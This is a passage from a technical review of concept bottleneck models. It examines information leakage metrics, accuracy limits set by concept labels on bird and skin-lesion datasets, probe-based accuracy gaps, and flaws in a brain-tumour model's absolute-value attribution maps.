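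Parisini and colleagues compared the measures with how class accuracy changes when a user corrects a model's concepts. They replaced predicted concepts with true ones in random order and recorded class accuracy. Some models had nearly equal concept accuracy, AUROC and F1 (which combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its detections that are right), yet their class accuracy changed very differently with the corrections. CTL and ICL were much better predictors of this change.

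They trace leakage to several causes. Weak concept supervision gives the class loss more control over the scores. When the concept set is incomplete, the encoder tends to send the missing information through the concepts it has, as in the model without R. An overly simple label predictor has a similar effect, because the encoder makes up for what the predictor can't compute. Vector representations, such as those in a CEM, can also hold more surplus information than a single number can.

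Moreau and colleagues' results support the point about simple label predictors. They replaced a linear label predictor with a more flexible one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class. Class accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the average CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and concept error halved.

Parisini and colleagues criticize the impurity scores. In their comparisons, the NIS tended to be lower where their own measures showed more leakage, when it should have been higher. They also found that the OIS was a worse indicator of the effect of corrections than CTL and ICL were.

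The evidence against the OIS is less clear. Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of the images out of the concept set and measured how much the representations revealed about them beyond what the true concepts did. Across models, the OIS had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 with this measure on five datasets, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the OIS can track withheld information fairly well and still be a poor predictor of what happens after a correction.

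### A low leakage score can accompany a poor explanation

Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage using pictures of fictional robots of two types. The concepts are body parts such as a round head or antennae, and the concept set deliberately omits some of the foot shapes in the test images. The table gives each model's CTL and ICL from a single training run. The last column comes from a separate test, averaged over ten runs, in which the researchers rounded some of the model's concept predictions to "present" or "absent". Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, so a loss of accuracy means that the predicted robot type depended on something other than those answers.

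| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with the model's own rounded answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a probability distribution. The energy-based CBM is trained to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together. It has almost no leakage by either measure because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, at least until someone corrects a concept. When CLIP generated the concept labels, its accuracy fell by 44.5 points in the rounding test.

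The ordinary CBM, by contrast, has a CTL well above zero, but rounding its answers did not reduce accuracy, so its label predictor apparently did not use the extra information. CTL measures the information in a score, and a simple label predictor may be unable to use all of it. For example, in the leaky model at the start, no single threshold on the veil score separates melanomas from the rest.

A bird classifier that perfectly copies each species' class-level labels also has no measurable leakage. Its CTL, ICL and OIS are all zero, even if none of its scores is grounded.

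Raman and colleagues found this gap in an experiment with simple drawings of two objects. The OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in any of their models, including models whose concept scores responded strongly to changes in the wrong part of the drawing. Both measures compare scores with labels, so neither can show which pixels a score came from. A leakage score therefore can't replace the masking tests.

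### Does better concept detection mean less leakage?

Moreau and colleagues trained a joint CBM on news articles with photographs, using 195 concepts such as "athletic performance", and divided the concepts into three groups by how accurately the model predicted them. Concepts in the middle and best groups had significantly lower CTL than those in the worst group. Concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL, as the veil and streaks example suggests.

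But they measured detection by root mean square error. When that error is zero, every score equals its label, so leakage is impossible. Scores can still leak a lot of information when AUROC is 1, so the result doesn't imply that a better AUROC goes with less leakage. The study also used similarity scores from pretrained models as labels instead of human judgements, and these labels may themselves reflect an article's topic.

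The link is weaker between models. On 15 CUB species, Moreau and colleagues' own model had a larger concept error than a competing one (0.273 against 0.201) but a lower CTL (0.045 against 0.065). On a collection of news texts, an independent CBM had the smallest concept error of the four models but by far the highest CTL (0.922). That figure may be an error, since the same model's other results were all below 0.05.

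In a cleaner comparison by Almudévar and colleagues, all the models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy on MPI3D, a collection of pictures of a robot arm holding an object. The researchers left the arm's horizontal position out of the concept set. Beyond what the true concepts reveal, the CBM's representation removed 28% of the uncertainty about this position, the CEM's removed 43%, and that of a model with an added penalty for surplus information removed none. Models with perfect concept accuracy therefore ranged from no leakage to a great deal of it.

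Some of the surplus information was irrelevant to the class. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the CBM's representation removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. CTL and ICL don't count this information because it concerns neither the class nor another concept.

### Remedies and their costs

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class removes the decimals, but it also turns both an uncertain 0.51 and a confident 0.99 into 1. Many rounded scores together can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this by randomly splitting a collection of digit images and treating each side of a split as a "concept". The label predictor had to tell odd digits from even ones.

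| Random concepts | Accuracy with rounded scores | Accuracy with unrounded scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hundred meaningless yes-or-no answers about an image are enough to predict its class fairly accurately. The problem can be worse in models that compute unrounded scores and classes using only linear steps. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), such models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 kinds of everyday images, even though their concepts were random strings of letters.

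Another approach is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, in the hope that they will capture the information the named concepts lack. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the model that had no R. Its AUROC for R averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, so it didn't reliably learn R. The scores for P and Q still predicted R with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69, compared with about 0.75 before the unit was added. In some runs, the unit also contained information about P and Q. Because it has no name, a user can't check it.

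Making the concept representations uncorrelated doesn't prevent leakage either. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test of concept whitening, each representation could still predict the other concepts, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

Almudévar and colleagues address the surplus directly by adding an information-bottleneck penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows when a concept's representation can't be predicted from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the representation towards 3 for every image with the concept and towards −3 for every image without it. It would draw the leaky model's 0.91 and 0.90 together. A weight, γ, sets the strength of the pull.

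| Model | Uncertainty removed about the withheld property, MPI3D | Class accuracy, MPI3D | Class accuracy, CUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| Penalty, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Penalty, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 77.4% |
| Penalty, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 73.5% |

How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much of the class the concepts can explain. On MPI3D they explain little, so accuracy falls sharply when the surplus information is removed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss isn't a defect, because the earlier accuracy came from information outside the concepts. A hospital choosing between the models might disagree, and would probably do better to add the missing concepts. On CUB, a low γ didn't reduce accuracy, but it also removed little of the surplus.

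Moreau and colleagues penalise CTL during training, using an estimate of it that the network can learn from. On the news articles, this lowered the average CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and class accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.0%. ICL also fell, although the penalty doesn't target it. The fall in CTL is weaker evidence than it would be for a model trained without the penalty, because the researchers trained this model to lower nearly the same measure they used to test it.

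## How much of the class prediction do the concept scores account for?

Leakage scores measure how much surplus information a concept's representation contains. A related method measures how much of a model's class accuracy its concepts can account for. It compares the model's own accuracy (native accuracy), the accuracy of a simple classifier given only the displayed concept scores (probe accuracy), and the accuracy of a classifier given the true concept labels instead (the concept-only reference).

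Suppose a skin-lesion model diagnoses 90% of lesions correctly, a probe on its concept scores reaches 84%, and a classifier given a dermatologist's concept labels reaches 78%. Unless the probe is too weak, the model gets 6 points of its accuracy from something other than the concept scores. Another 6 points come from information that is in the scores but not in the labels. This extra information may be leakage, or the scores may describe the lesion in more detail than the labels do.

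The reference also indicates how complete the concept set is. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a set as complete if the image gives almost no information about the class beyond what the true concepts give, that is, if $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$.

### What true labels support on CUB

Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict a bird's species from the crowdworkers' labels for the 112 concepts. They left out the class-level labels because each species has its own list of them, which would be enough to identify it. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right for 37.5% of the test photographs. Guessing would be right for 0.5%, and the reported accuracies of widely used CBMs and CEMs are above 70%.

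A model can exceed 37.5% without leakage, because the labels contain errors. If two species differ only in wing colour and the crowdworkers misjudge it in 20% of photographs, a classifier given their labels can be right at most 80% of the time. A model that detects the colour correctly can reach 100%. The labels are also yes-or-no, while a photograph shows how yellow a belly is. The classifiers had only 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species, so more data might have helped.

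Saralajew and colleagues therefore call 37% the centre of a reference band, although they don't give its width. Using only the labels that crowdworkers were most certain of lowered accuracy to about 25%, because it discarded so many labels, so it doesn't give a better reference.

### Lesions with the same concepts and different diagnoses

Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, calculated a limit on how accurately concept grades alone can predict the diagnosis in Derm7pt. They grouped its 1,011 lesions by concept profile, meaning the full set of grades on the seven checklist criteria. Of the 305 profiles, 50 (16.4%) include both melanomas and other lesions. For example, four lesions share a profile with irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil, but only two of them are melanomas. A classifier that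 sees only the profile must give all four the same diagnosis, so it gets two wrong.

The 255 consistent profiles cover 705 lesions, and such a classifier can get all of them right. The 50 conflicting profiles cover 306 lesions. Choosing the more common diagnosis in each profile gets 226 of these right, so the highest possible accuracy is

$$\frac{705 + 226}{1011} = 92.1\%$$

Always answering "not melanoma" would be right for 75.1% of the lesions. Of the 252 melanomas, 54% have a conflicting profile, compared with 22% of the other lesions.

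Nápoles and colleagues conclude that no CBM with rounded concepts can exceed 92.1%. This limit assumes that the model predicts every concept correctly, but a real model can give different rounded answers for two lesions with the same labels. In one of the paper's examples, a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) are both labeled as having only hairpin-shaped blood vessels. The researchers suspect that the labels are wrong and that the melanoma has irregular pigmentation and irregular vessels. A model that detected these features would have lower measured concept accuracy but could tell the two lesions apart. A model could also separate them by making concept errors that depend on the diagnosis, which would be leakage. An accuracy above 92.1% is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model leaks.

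The limit is also probably too high. Derm7pt has only 3.3 lesions per profile on average, and a profile with one lesion can't contain conflicting diagnoses, so a larger collection would probably reveal more conflicts. The calculation also picks the best diagnosis for each profile using all the lesions, whereas the classifiers behind CUB's 37.5% were tested on photographs they hadn't seen, so the two figures are not comparable. Finally, the profiles use graded criteria. A model that uses seven yes-or-no criteria can distinguish only 128 profiles, so its limit is the same or lower.

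Nápoles and colleagues propose removing all 306 lesions with conflicting profiles, which raises the limit to 100%. This also removes more than half of the melanomas and doesn't make the concepts more informative. Their best model classified 90% of the lesions in the filtered test set correctly, with a concept accuracy of 70%. Always answering "not melanoma" would be correct for 84% of the filtered collection.

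A milder filter removes only the non-melanomas from the conflicting profiles. After this filter, every profile contains only one diagnosis, so the limit is 100%. Nápoles and colleagues give the limit as 83.2%, apparently by mistake. The filter keeps 83.2% of the lesions, which may be where the number comes from. Their best models reach 85% on this set.

### Limits for finer diagnoses and artificial images

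Concepts are much less predictive when there are more diagnoses to choose from. *DermKG* (2026), a system that links 48 skin concepts to diseases, can reach at most 38.9% on fine-grained diagnosis, even with perfect concepts from a dermatologist. Many diseases fit a short description such as "erythematous plaque" (a raised red patch). In 70.8% of the system's errors, the lesion had exactly the same concepts as a training lesion from the wrongly predicted category, so better concept detection can't fix these errors.

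Artificial images give the clearest comparison because their labels contain no mistakes. On MPI3D, which has images of a robot arm, Almudévar and colleagues also tested two models that predict the class from rounded concept scores. These models predicted the concepts perfectly but got the class right for only 24.2% of the images, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary CBM. About three quarters of the CBM's accuracy therefore depended on information that the concepts don't contain. On Shapes3D, the figures were 29.7% and 100%.

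On CUB, the same two models were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than the CBM. The concept accuracy of 96% suggests that the labels were class-level. If they were, the rounded answers could reproduce each species' list of attributes. The small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the visible attributes are enough to identify the species.

### What a probe recovers from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues define three gaps between accuracies:

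$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = A_{\text{native}} - A_{\text{scores}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{encoding}} = A_{\text{scores}} - A_{\text{rounded}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{embedding}} = A_{\text{vectors}} - A_{\text{scores}}$$

$A_{\text{native}}$ is the model's own class accuracy. The others are the accuracies of logistic-regression probes that take the concept scores, the rounded scores, or a CEM's concept vectors as input. The bypass gap estimates how much accuracy comes from outside the scores, and the encoding gap estimates how much depends on the detail that rounding removes. The embedding gap estimates how much class information the vectors contain that the scores don't.

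The table gives the CUB results in percent and the gaps in percentage points. "Constrained" is the model that computes each concept score from a single small patch. It has no trained class output, so its bypass gap is zero by design.

| Labels and model | Native | Scores | Rounded | Vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance-level, CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
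| Instance-level, CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Instance-level, constrained | – | 25.2 | 21.8 | – | 0 | 3.4 | – |
| Class-level, CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Class-level, CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Class-level, constrained | – | 42.8 | 46.0 | – | 0 | −3.2 | – |

With instance-level labels, the CEM identifies 67.5% of the birds, but a probe on its concept scores identifies only 52.2%. A probe on its concept vectors identifies 68.6%, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores.

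The CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so bypassing them cannot explain its gaps. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores, and this could account for part of the gap. The CBM's results therefore suggest that the method can produce a gap of 1 to 4 points without any bypass. The CEM's 15.3-point gap is far larger, but its 7.2-point gap with class-level labels is less clear-cut. The embedding gap of 5.3 points is better evidence in that case, because it compares two probes trained in the same way.

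A logistic-regression probe might also miss information that a more flexible one would find. Saralajew and colleagues argue that their probe is strong enough because it matches the CEM's native accuracy when given the vectors. But a CEM's own label predictor is usually linear too, so a linear probe can match it on the vectors and still miss information in the 112 scores. When the researchers predicted species from true labels, the neural network beat the linear classifier by 5 points in one comparison. A similar improvement on the scores would narrow the CEM's 15-point gap but not close it.

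### Do the model's own predictions follow the scores?

A probe shows how well the scores can predict the class, but the model may not use them that way. A CEM's scores might support an accuracy of 52% even if its label predictor ignored them. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also be right about different images, so it is useful to compare individual predictions. With class-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's scores and found the species with the most similar list of concept labels. This species matched the CEM's own prediction for 79.5% of photographs.

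Debot and Marra test the dependence more directly. They replace the sidechannel's content with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training set, and check whether the predicted class changes. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_n = \bar{y}_n\,\right]$$

Here $y_n$ is the normal prediction for image *n* and $\bar{y}_n$ is the prediction without the sidechannel's information. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, gives about 56% to 64%.

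A low score doesn't always mean the concepts are incomplete. Suppose the class is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the class, but a linear label predictor can't compute this rule, so the model has to use the sidechannel. A nonlinear label predictor could fix this without additional concepts.

Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch off their model's entire sidechannel during training, which encourages the model to rely on the concepts where they are sufficient. They report that the sidechannel then mainly helps with classes that the concepts can't predict. Users can also switch off the sidechannel at test time to get a prediction based only on concepts.

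### Consistent mistakes can identify a species

The CBM trained on instance-level labels is only about 80% accurate on the concepts, yet 52.1% of the birds can be classified correctly from its rounded concept scores, compared with only 37.5% from the crowdworkers' answers. The extra information can't be in the scores' decimals, because rounding removes them.

One explanation is that the model makes the same mistakes for every bird of a species. If it always labels the plain wings of one sparrow species as striped, "striped wings" helps identify that species even though the label is wrong. Crowdworkers' mistakes vary more from photograph to photograph, so they help less. A more favourable explanation is that the model averages out the crowdworkers' errors during training and so labels the birds more accurately than they did. The accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations,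 but localisation and occlusion tests can help.

With class-level labels, rounding lowers accuracy by less than 1 point for the CEM and the CBM. A small encoding gap therefore doesn't imply that the scores contain little surplus information. For the constrained model, rounding raises accuracy by 3 points. Rounding can't add information, so the increase must come from how the probe learns.

### How model design changes the accounting

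Saralajew and colleagues changed one part of a model at a time to find out how class information gets into the concept scores. They trained each version on class-level labels, froze it and fitted a linear probe to its scores. Some versions use ResNet50, an ordinary network whose features can depend on most or all of the 224-pixel-wide image. Others use BagNet, in which each feature depends on a small square patch. Most versions compute separate features for each concept, but two use shared features.

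| Version | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy | Concept AUROC (× 100) | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | whole image | 95.8% | 92.9 | 72.1% |
| BagNet | 33 | 90.4% | 83.2 | 42.8% |
| BagNet | 17 | 84.0% | 80.0 | 32.0% |
| BagNet | 9 | 76.2% | 74.0 | 15.9% |
| BagNet, joint training | 33 | 70.6% | 72.4 | 55.0% |
| ResNet50, shared features | whole image | 82.5% | 84.0 | 64.7% |
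| BagNet, shared features | 33 | 77.2% | 70.5 | 20.6% |

Reducing the visible patch from the whole image to 33 pixels lowers probe accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as the bird's overall shape. Concept accuracy also falls, which is consistent with this. The researchers acknowledge that changing the backbone may affect more than patch size.

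Joint training is more clearly harmful. The concept scores predict species better, with probe accuracy rising from 43% to 55%, but they describe the birds less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%. Concept AUROC also falls, by 11 points, so it does reflect the harm in this case.

The length of the network's feature vector can also carry class information. In a standard CBM, a concept's score is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. A long feature vector can therefore push many scores to extremes at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but class accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Fixing the lengths also confines all the scores to a narrow range, which may make them harder for the label predictor to use.

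Saralajew and colleagues emphasise that the 43% reached by the constrained model, the 33-pixel BagNet, is close to the 37% reference. But the model learned from class-level labels, while the reference comes from instance-level labels. When trained on instance-level labels, the model reaches only 25%. A result close to the reference also doesn't show that the concept scores contain the right information, because the class-level version still predicts many body and wing concepts from the head.

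### ConceptM³oE's residual path

ConceptM³oE, the brain-tumour classifier with four experts, predicts the class from concept vectors, as a CEM does. It can also add a residual path to each vector. For concept *k* in expert *e*, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_{e,k} = \mathbf{m}_{e,k} + \gamma\,\psi_{e,k}(\mathbf{z}_e)$$

$\mathbf{m}_{e,k}$ is the same mixture of "present" and "absent" vectors as in a CEM. In the second term, $\mathbf{z}_e$ is the expert's internal description of the slide, and $\psi_{e,k}$ is a learned function that reduces it to 16 numbers. This term is on when γ is 1 and off when γ is 0. When it is on, the vector for "mitotic activity" can contain any information about the slide that is in $\mathbf{z}_e$, even if the mitotic score is close to zero.

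Wang and colleagues support the design with a proposition that adding concept vectors to $\mathbf{z}_e$ can't reduce the information about the class. Their proof is that a label predictor that still receives $\mathbf{z}_e$ can give the concept vectors zero weight and do as well as before. But in the paper's formula, the class output receives only the concept vectors, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that the actual model keeps all the information. If the proposition did apply, the label predictor could predict the class without using any of the concepts, so the concepts might not explain its prediction.

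### What happens when only the scores remain

Wang and colleagues also trained versions that predict the class from the concept scores alone. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over ten folds, for these versions and for an ablation of the residual path.

| Concepts used | Vectors with residual | Vectors without residual | Scores only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue concepts | 0.752 | 0.773 | – |
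| Biomarkers | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.415 |
| Both, on one level | 0.749 | 0.753 | – |
| Both, on two levels | 0.769 | 0.736 | 0.368 |

In the two-level version, the tissue concepts help predict the biomarkers. Wang and colleagues call the versions without the residual "hard" and describe them as strict information bottlenecks. These versions aren't hard in Nápoles and colleagues' sense, because each concept still has a 16-number vector computed from $\mathbf{z}_e$. Only the versions in the last column compute the class output from the scores alone.

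Removing the residual path makes little difference to macro-F1, which rises slightly in three comparisons and falls by about 0.03 in the two-level one. That fall could easily be chance, because the results vary between folds with a standard deviation of about 0.12, but Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that residual paths become essential in deeper hierarchies. The versions without the residual path also used different class balancing during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the path's effect.

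In the comparison of bottleneck types, macro-F1 is 0.749 with biomarker vectors and 0.415 with biomarker scores. The paper lists the 0.749 version as the standard one, but in the ablation, macro-F1 is 0.749 without the residual and 0.722 with it. The main result of 0.773 also matches a version without the residual. If these matching results come from the same runs, the residual path can't explain the model's good performance, and the model's advantage over the scores-only version would have to come from the vectors.

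### Two readings of the fall to 0.415

Wang and colleagues argue that the vectors preserve useful variation within each concept, as well as evidence outside the predefined concepts. This is reasonable in pathology, where two areas of necrosis with the same score can look different in ways that may matter for the diagnosis.

To support this, they estimate that the vectors contain 12.3 to 14.2 nats of information about the class, compared with at most 3.3 for the scores. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) These estimates can't be correct as amounts of information, because there are only four tumour classes and the maximum is therefore ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The estimator assumes that the data follow bell-shaped distributions, and it was applied to about 200 slides and up to 20 dimensions. The estimates may still reflect a real difference between vectors and scores, but they don't show how large it is.

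A sceptic would say that the named concepts don't account for the class prediction. The vector model can use up to 16 numbers per concept to predict the class, but the reader sees only one. When the model has only that number for each concept, macro-F1 falls by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. The ablation supports this reading, since performance holds up without the residual but not without the vectors.

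However, the scores-only version may understate how well concept scores can predict the class. Its AUROC is lower (0.645 against 0.726), which probably means that it learned the concepts less well. It also learned slowly. In the two-level version, Wang and colleagues found almost no class information in the tissue scores for the first 64 epochs (passes through the training data). Training stops after 30 epochs without improvement on the validation slides, so it may have ended too early in some folds. The 0.415 comes from this separately trained model, so it doesn't measure how well the vector model's own scores can predict the class.

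A probe on the vector model's frozen scores would provide that measurement, with a classifier trained on the true concept labels as the reference. Wang and colleagues report neither. The reference classifier could well score low, since a neuropathologist in one of their case studies called the six most influential concepts reasonable but not enough on their own to justify a diagnosis of ependymoma. If its macro-F1 were only about 0.4, the concept set would be too small for the task, but if it were 0.7, the main problem would be how the scores-only model learned its concepts.

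## How is a concept-to-class attribution map made, and how should it be read?

A concept attribution map breaks the class output down by concept, whereas a probe treats all the concept scores together. Each cell shows how much one concept, such as necrosis, contributes to one class, such as "high-grade tumour", either for a single image or averaged over many.

The table lists four common ways to fill the cells. $f_y$ is the label predictor's output for class *y*, $\hat{c}_j$ is the score for concept *j*, and $w_{y,j}$ is the weight on that score for class *y* in a linear label predictor.

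| Method | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | $w_{y,j}$ | How much does the class output change when the score rises by 1? |
| Weight × score | $w_{y,j}\,\hat{c}_j$ | How much does this image's score add to the class output? |
| Gradient × input | $\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial \hat{c}_j}\,\hat{c}_j$ | How much would the score add if the label predictor were a straight line with its present slope? |
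| Removal | $f_y(\hat{c}) - f_y(\hat{c}_{j \to 0})$ | How much does the output fall if this score becomes 0 and the others stay the same? |

In the skin-lesion checklist, the weights are the same for every lesion, but weight times score varies. The lesion with 3.7 points gets 1.8 from the pigment network, 1.6 from the veil and 0.3 from the streaks.

A large weight doesn't imply a large contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that return $1.05 and $10 for every dollar. The second has the larger weight, but if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000.

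Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw both kinds of map. A diagram of the weights connects "citrus fruit" to both "orange" and "lemon". For single photographs, they chart each concept's contribution, which is its weight times its score, after rescaling each score so that its average over the training images is 0. Each contribution is therefore relative to an average training image. A below-average score with a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the lack of "a rosy breast" counts towards "red-headed woodpecker".

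### When the methods disagree

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient times input and removal both equal weight times score when the label predictor is linear. When it is not linear, the two methods can differ. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes gradient times input as treating the whole network as roughly linear.

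Suppose the output is the probability of melanoma instead of points, so that 3.7 points become 0.67. Gradient times input then gives the pigment network a contribution of 0.40, and removal gives 0.42. Insertion, the third method from Kůr and colleagues, starts with all scores at 0 and adds one concept. It gives only 0.18. Measured in points, all three methods give 1.8.

Contributions may also not sum to the output. If the output is 4 when both the network and the veil are present and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers it by 4, so the two contributions total 8.

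The effect of removing a concept also depends on what replaces it. In a concept embedding model, absence has its own vector, so a vector of zeros doesn't mean "absent". Wang and colleagues define a removal score for ConceptM³oE that replaces a concept's vector with a neutral one, such as its "absent" vector or its average. The score is positive when the concept supports the class and negative when it counts against the class. However, their maps show a different measure.

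### The ConceptM³oE map

For each test slide and each expert, Wang and colleagues apply gradient times input to a concept's 16-number vector, add up the results and take the absolute value:

$$\phi = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{\partial y}{\partial c_i}\,c_i\right|$$

Here *y* is the output for a class and $c_i$ is the *i*th number in the vector. For each class, they average φ over the test slides that truly belong to it, including those the model misclassified, first within each fold and then over the folds. One version of the map keeps the four experts separate. The other combines them, weighting each by its gate weight on each slide.

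The tissue concepts and the protein markers have separate maps. Some of the values are:

| Map | Class | Concept | Expert | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue | High-grade | Pleomorphism | Combined | 0.41 |
| Tissue | High-grade | Pleomorphism | Slide | 0.70 |
| Tissue | Low-grade | Mitotic activity | Redundancy | 1.21 |
| Tissue | Ependymoma | Cellularity | Slide | 0.58 |
| Markers | High-grade | H3K27M | Combined | 1.54 |
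| Markers | Low-grade | ALK1 | Redundancy | 2.58 |
| Markers | Low-grade | GFAP | Graph | 1.94 |
| Markers | Non-glial | INI1 | Synergy | 2.46 |

The values for single experts do not include the gate weights, which can change how concepts rank. On low-grade slides, the average gate weight is 0.215 for the redundancy expert and 0.527 for the graph expert. Multiplying by these averages reduces ALK1's value in the redundancy expert from 2.58 to roughly 0.55, and GFAP's value in the graph expert from 1.94 to roughly 1.02, so GFAP's value becomes the larger of the two.

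The tissue map also doesn't explain the final class output directly. In the paper's appendix, the tissue vectors feed a first-stage class output. The final output then receives the first stage's four class probabilities and the marker vectors. Pleomorphism's 0.41 is therefore its contribution to the first-stage output for "high-grade". (The paper's main formula instead sends both sets of vectors straight to the final output.)

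### What the absolute value hides

Suppose a concept has the vector (0.5, 2) on one slide, and the gradients are (2, −1). The sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1, so the concept lowers the class output. On a second slide, the vector is (0.6, 0.4) and the gradients are (1, 1). The sum is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the concept raises the output. The map ignores the sign and records 1 for both slides, so their average is 1, although the signed average is 0.

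Taking absolute values also keeps noise from cancelling. Suppose a concept's contribution is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Over 50 slides, the signed average will usually be within about 0.3 of 0, and more slides will bring it closer, but the average absolute value will stay near 0.8 however many slides there are. A concept that adds 0.6 on every slide would rank below this noise.

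The same problem arises when the map combines experts. If two experts have equal gate weights and a concept contributes +1 in one and −1 in the other, the effects cancel in the model but not in the map.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless interpret their values as showing whether a concept raises or lowers a class output. They take the large values for ALK1, H3K27M and INI1 on low-grade slides to mean that the model uses the absence of high-grade markers to confirm a low-grade tumour. The values would be just as large if these vectors lowered the low-grade output. They also write that INI1, a protein that some non-glial tumours lose, supports "high-grade" when present and "non-glial" when lost. The large values in both classes fit this reading and its opposite equally well.

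Rosenthal fibres, which are typical of one low-grade tumour, have small values for high-grade (0.16) and non-glial tumours (0.10). A small absolute value means the concept has little effect in either direction. The paper calls this learned negative evidence, but strong evidence against a class would produce a large absolute value.

The simplest remedy is to report the signed average next to the absolute one. Another is to average the positive and negative parts separately, which would give 0.5 for each in the two-slide example. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) splits pixel attributions this way because pooling them into non-negative values treats evidence against a class the same as evidence for it.

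Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, combine the sign with two other checks. They studied a network that detects tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue, using measurements of the cell nuclei as concepts. Their relevance score is

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

$R^2$ measures how well a linear model can predict the concept from the network's activations. $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's sensitivity to the concept over many images. The score is therefore near 0 if the network doesn't capture the concept or if the concept's effect has no consistent direction. When scores were scaled to between −1 and 1, a texture measure called contrast scored 0.25. Another, called correlation, scored −1, which means that higher correlation pushed the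 network towards "not tumour". A shape measure that the network captured poorly scored about 0.

### Other limits of the map

Wang and colleagues acknowledge three limits. First, gradient times input is a linear approximation around the model's current state. This may matter less here than usual, because the paper lists a single predictor layer. If that layer is linear, the approximation gives the exact effect of replacing a concept's vector with zeros, but zeros still don't represent the concept's absence.

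Second, the map doesn't show what happens when a concept is removed. The model computes the marker vectors partly from the tissue vectors, so removing a tissue concept would also change the marker vectors. The tissue map leaves out this effect.

A removal test can check whether a map's ranking is useful. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes one for a model that predicts patients' deaths from clinical records. Removing the 26 concepts ranked most important, out of 64, changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random. A similar result for ConceptM³oE would show that concepts with high attributions matter more to the output than others, but not that they are named correctly.

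The third limit is that values from different paths through the model aren't comparable, because the outputs they explain have different scales. ALK1's higher value (2.58, against 0.41 for pleomorphism) therefore doesn't show that markers matter more than tissue. Wang and colleagues sometimes make such comparisons anyway. They take the small tissue values for non-glial tumours as a sign that the model relies on markers for this class, and their case studies list tissue concepts and markers together among the highest contributors to a prediction.

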